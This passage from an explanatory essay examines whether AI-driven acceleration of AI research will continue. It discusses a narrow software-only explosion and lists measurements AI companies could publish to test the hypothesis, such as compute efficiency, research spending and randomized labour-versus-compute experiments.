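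Linch (2026) goes further in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* and suggests that this year's twofold acceleration may soon become fourfold and then eightfold. But Cotra's formula implies that each further doubling needs much more help from AI than the one before. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would also have produced an acceleration in 2026, so we can't infer from the doubling alone whether another will follow.

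### An explosion that stays narrow

So far, *S* has stood for AI software in general. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow ability, which helps to improve AI software, from broad ability, which the rest of the economy needs. Only narrow ability has to improve for the loop to keep going.

AI could keep getting better at making AI software efficient without improving nearly as fast at law or management. This might happen if broad ability depends on data that more efficient software can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

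They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. While trying to improve its benchmark scores, an AI might discover a method that lets models learn from very little data and keep learning while people use them. That would be the clearest example of link four of the hypothesis. The discovery might come sooner if research is accelerating, but it doesn't require an explosion, since a narrow AI working at a steady pace could also make it.

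### Which measurements would decide

AI companies could settle much of this disagreement with information they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues list the information they would like companies to publish, including how fast the companies' methods are improving and how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

| Measurement | What it would help decide |
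| --- | --- |
| Compute needed each year to train a model to the same level | Whether software efficiency triples each year or grows much faster |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research | How fast research effort grows, and so whether the returns exceed 1 |
| Research output of similar teams given older and newer models at random | How much each index point adds to research effort |
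| Progress of teams given different amounts of labour and compute at random | Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips |
| Results of the same new methods in small and large models | Whether cheap experiments are informative enough |

The experiment with labour and compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

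This would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 1.3 times if σ is 0.5 and by 1.5 times if σ is 2, a difference few managers could detect. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8 and 4.3. A company could not hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI agents as others while keeping their experiment compute the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour for such experiments because it costs less.
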